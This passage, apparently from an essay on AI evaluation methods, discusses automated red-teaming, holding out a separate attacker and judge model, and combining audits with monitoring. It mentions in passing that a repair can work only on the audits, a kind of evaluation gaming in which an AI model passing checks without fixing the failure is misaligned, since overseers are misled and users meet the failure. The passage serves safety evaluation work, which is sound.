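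Automated red-teaming has an advantage here because an attacker model can easily write fresh tests. But tests from the attacker that supplied the training data will miss the same kinds of failure that the data missed, as A3's low failure rate on its own hypotheses suggests. It is safer to hold out a different attacker and judge as well as different conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations and adversarial audits with monitoring during training and deployment, since each has shortcomings. Monitoring real use may reveal that a repair works only on the audits, but by then users will have encountered the failure.
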